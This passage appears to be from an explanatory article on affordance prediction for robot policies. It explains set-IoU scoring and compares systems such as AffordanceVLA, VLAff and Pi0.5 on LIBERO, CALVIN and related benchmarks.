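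To score a set of masks, the software pairs each predicted mask with at most one correct mask, choosing the pairs that give the highest total IoU. The set score is

set IoU = (1/K) · Σ IoU of each pair

where K is the number of predicted masks or the number of correct masks, whichever is larger. Suppose a model marks two of the three mug handles, with IoUs of 0.8 and 0.7, and misses the other. Its set IoU is (0.8 + 0.7 + 0)/3, or 0.50. Marking an extra region that isn't a handle would also lower the score.

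The benchmark also reports how many of the true regions a model found, how many of the regions it predicted were correct, and how far its count was from the true number. A predicted region counts as correct only if its IoU with the true region it is paired with is at least 0.5. The table covers 200 scenes kept out of training, with the part named in the prompt.

| System | Set IoU, out of 100 | Correct regions found | Predicted regions that were correct | Average counting error |
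|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 53.6 | 53.3% | 65.6% | 1.73 |
| Affordance2Action's mask model | 56.8 | 56.3% | 62.7% | 1.60 |
| Affordance2Action's labelling system | 67.9 | 73.9% | 71.6% | 1.23 |

The mask model found slightly more regions than SAM 3, but a larger share of its regions were wrong. The labelling system did much better by correcting its masks click by click. The system takes about 16 seconds per query, which is fine for preparing training data but too slow to guide a robot arm.

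A robot picking up one mug needs only one good handle, and the policies in Affordance2Action use only the region where the mask model's confidence is highest. Their success rates therefore don't show whether knowing about the other handles helps. It could help when the preferred mug is out of reach, but the robot would need a way to choose another.

### New scenes and new objects

The gains described so far are mostly on tasks the policies had practised, though CALVIN tests them in a room they didn't train in. There, the robot completed all five instructions in 75.9% of trials with affordance training, compared with 62.8% without it.

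LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 test cases that cover more kinds of change, including camera angle, lighting, object layout and the wording of instructions. AffordanceVLA succeeded in 62.9% of them and the original Pi0 in 45.5%. Yu and colleagues attribute the gains under new camera angles and robot conditions mainly to the simulated recordings, which the original Pi0 lacked. They give no LIBERO-Plus score for the version of Pi0 that had those recordings.

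A better test of the affordance examples is to vary their number while keeping the robot recordings fixed. Increasing the number from 3 million to 8.8 million raised success on LIBERO-Plus from about 57% to 63%. Success with reworded instructions rose from about 77% to 87%, and with new layouts from 77% to 89%. But affordance examples didn't replace robot data. A version trained without the simulated recordings scored 44.2%, about the same as Pi0.

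AffordVLA also did better than its competitors in unfamiliar scenes. After training only on tidy RoboTwin scenes, it had an average success rate of 28.8% in scenes with clutter and different lighting and textures, compared with 10.2% for RDT and 6.6% for Pi0.

VLAff was tested furthest from its training data, because it controlled robots that it had no recordings of. It succeeded in 83.0% of 100 simulated trials and 68.0% of 50 trials in real kitchens, with tasks such as opening a drawer and lifting a kettle. VidBot, an earlier system that also learns from human video, scored 85.0% and 52.0%. With 50 real trials each, the 16-point gap in real kitchens could be due to chance. The specific objects were new to VLAff, but its training videos probably included many drawers and kettles.

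VLAff shows that a robot with affordance predictions can do household tasks without robot demonstrations. The two systems compared both predict where and how to move, so their scores can't show whether a policy trained on robot data would have done better. Most of VLAff's failures came from starting to move in the wrong direction, even though it first gets a rough direction from a second model, such as GPT.

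### Strong policies without the step

The size of the gain also depends on the starting policy. The table compares AffordanceVLA with Pi0 and with the best other policy Yu and colleagues list for each test.

| Test | Pi0 | AffordanceVLA | Best other policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 94.4% | 95.8% | F1-VLA, 95.7% |
| CALVIN, instructions completed out of 5 | 3.84 | 4.33 | Seer-Large, 4.28 |
| RoboCasa, 24 kitchen tasks | 62.5% | 65.0% | GR00T N1.6, 66.2% |
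| LIBERO-Plus | 45.5% | 62.9% | Pi0.5, 84.2% |

None of the policies in the last column has a separate affordance step, though F1-VLA and Seer-Large predict future images as an intermediate step. On LIBERO-Plus, Pi0.5 roughly matched AffordanceVLA with reworded instructions (86.3% against 86.5%) and did far better with new camera angles (67.3% against 35.0%) and noisy images (87.3% against 34.5%). Moving to a better general policy therefore raised success much more than adding affordance predictions to an older one.

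The same seems to be true of Affordance2Action. Pi0 scored 96.8% on LIBERO-Object in Yu and colleagues' table, above the 94.4% that Liu and colleagues got with painted masks. Pi0 is a much larger policy with much more training, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the masks, but it suggests that they mainly help small policies catch up with larger ones.

However, Pi0.5's results don't prove that robot data alone is enough. Yu and colleagues point out that its training also included targets such as boxes around objects, which it doesn't have to produce during use. AffordVLA similarly learns about locations in training and then runs without a separate affordance step. It beat plain Pi0.5 on the eight real tasks, which suggests that explicit training on parts can still improve a strong policy. It's unclear whether AffordanceVLA's predictions would do the same, because Yu and colleagues haven't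 added them to Pi0.5 and trained both versions on the same recordings.
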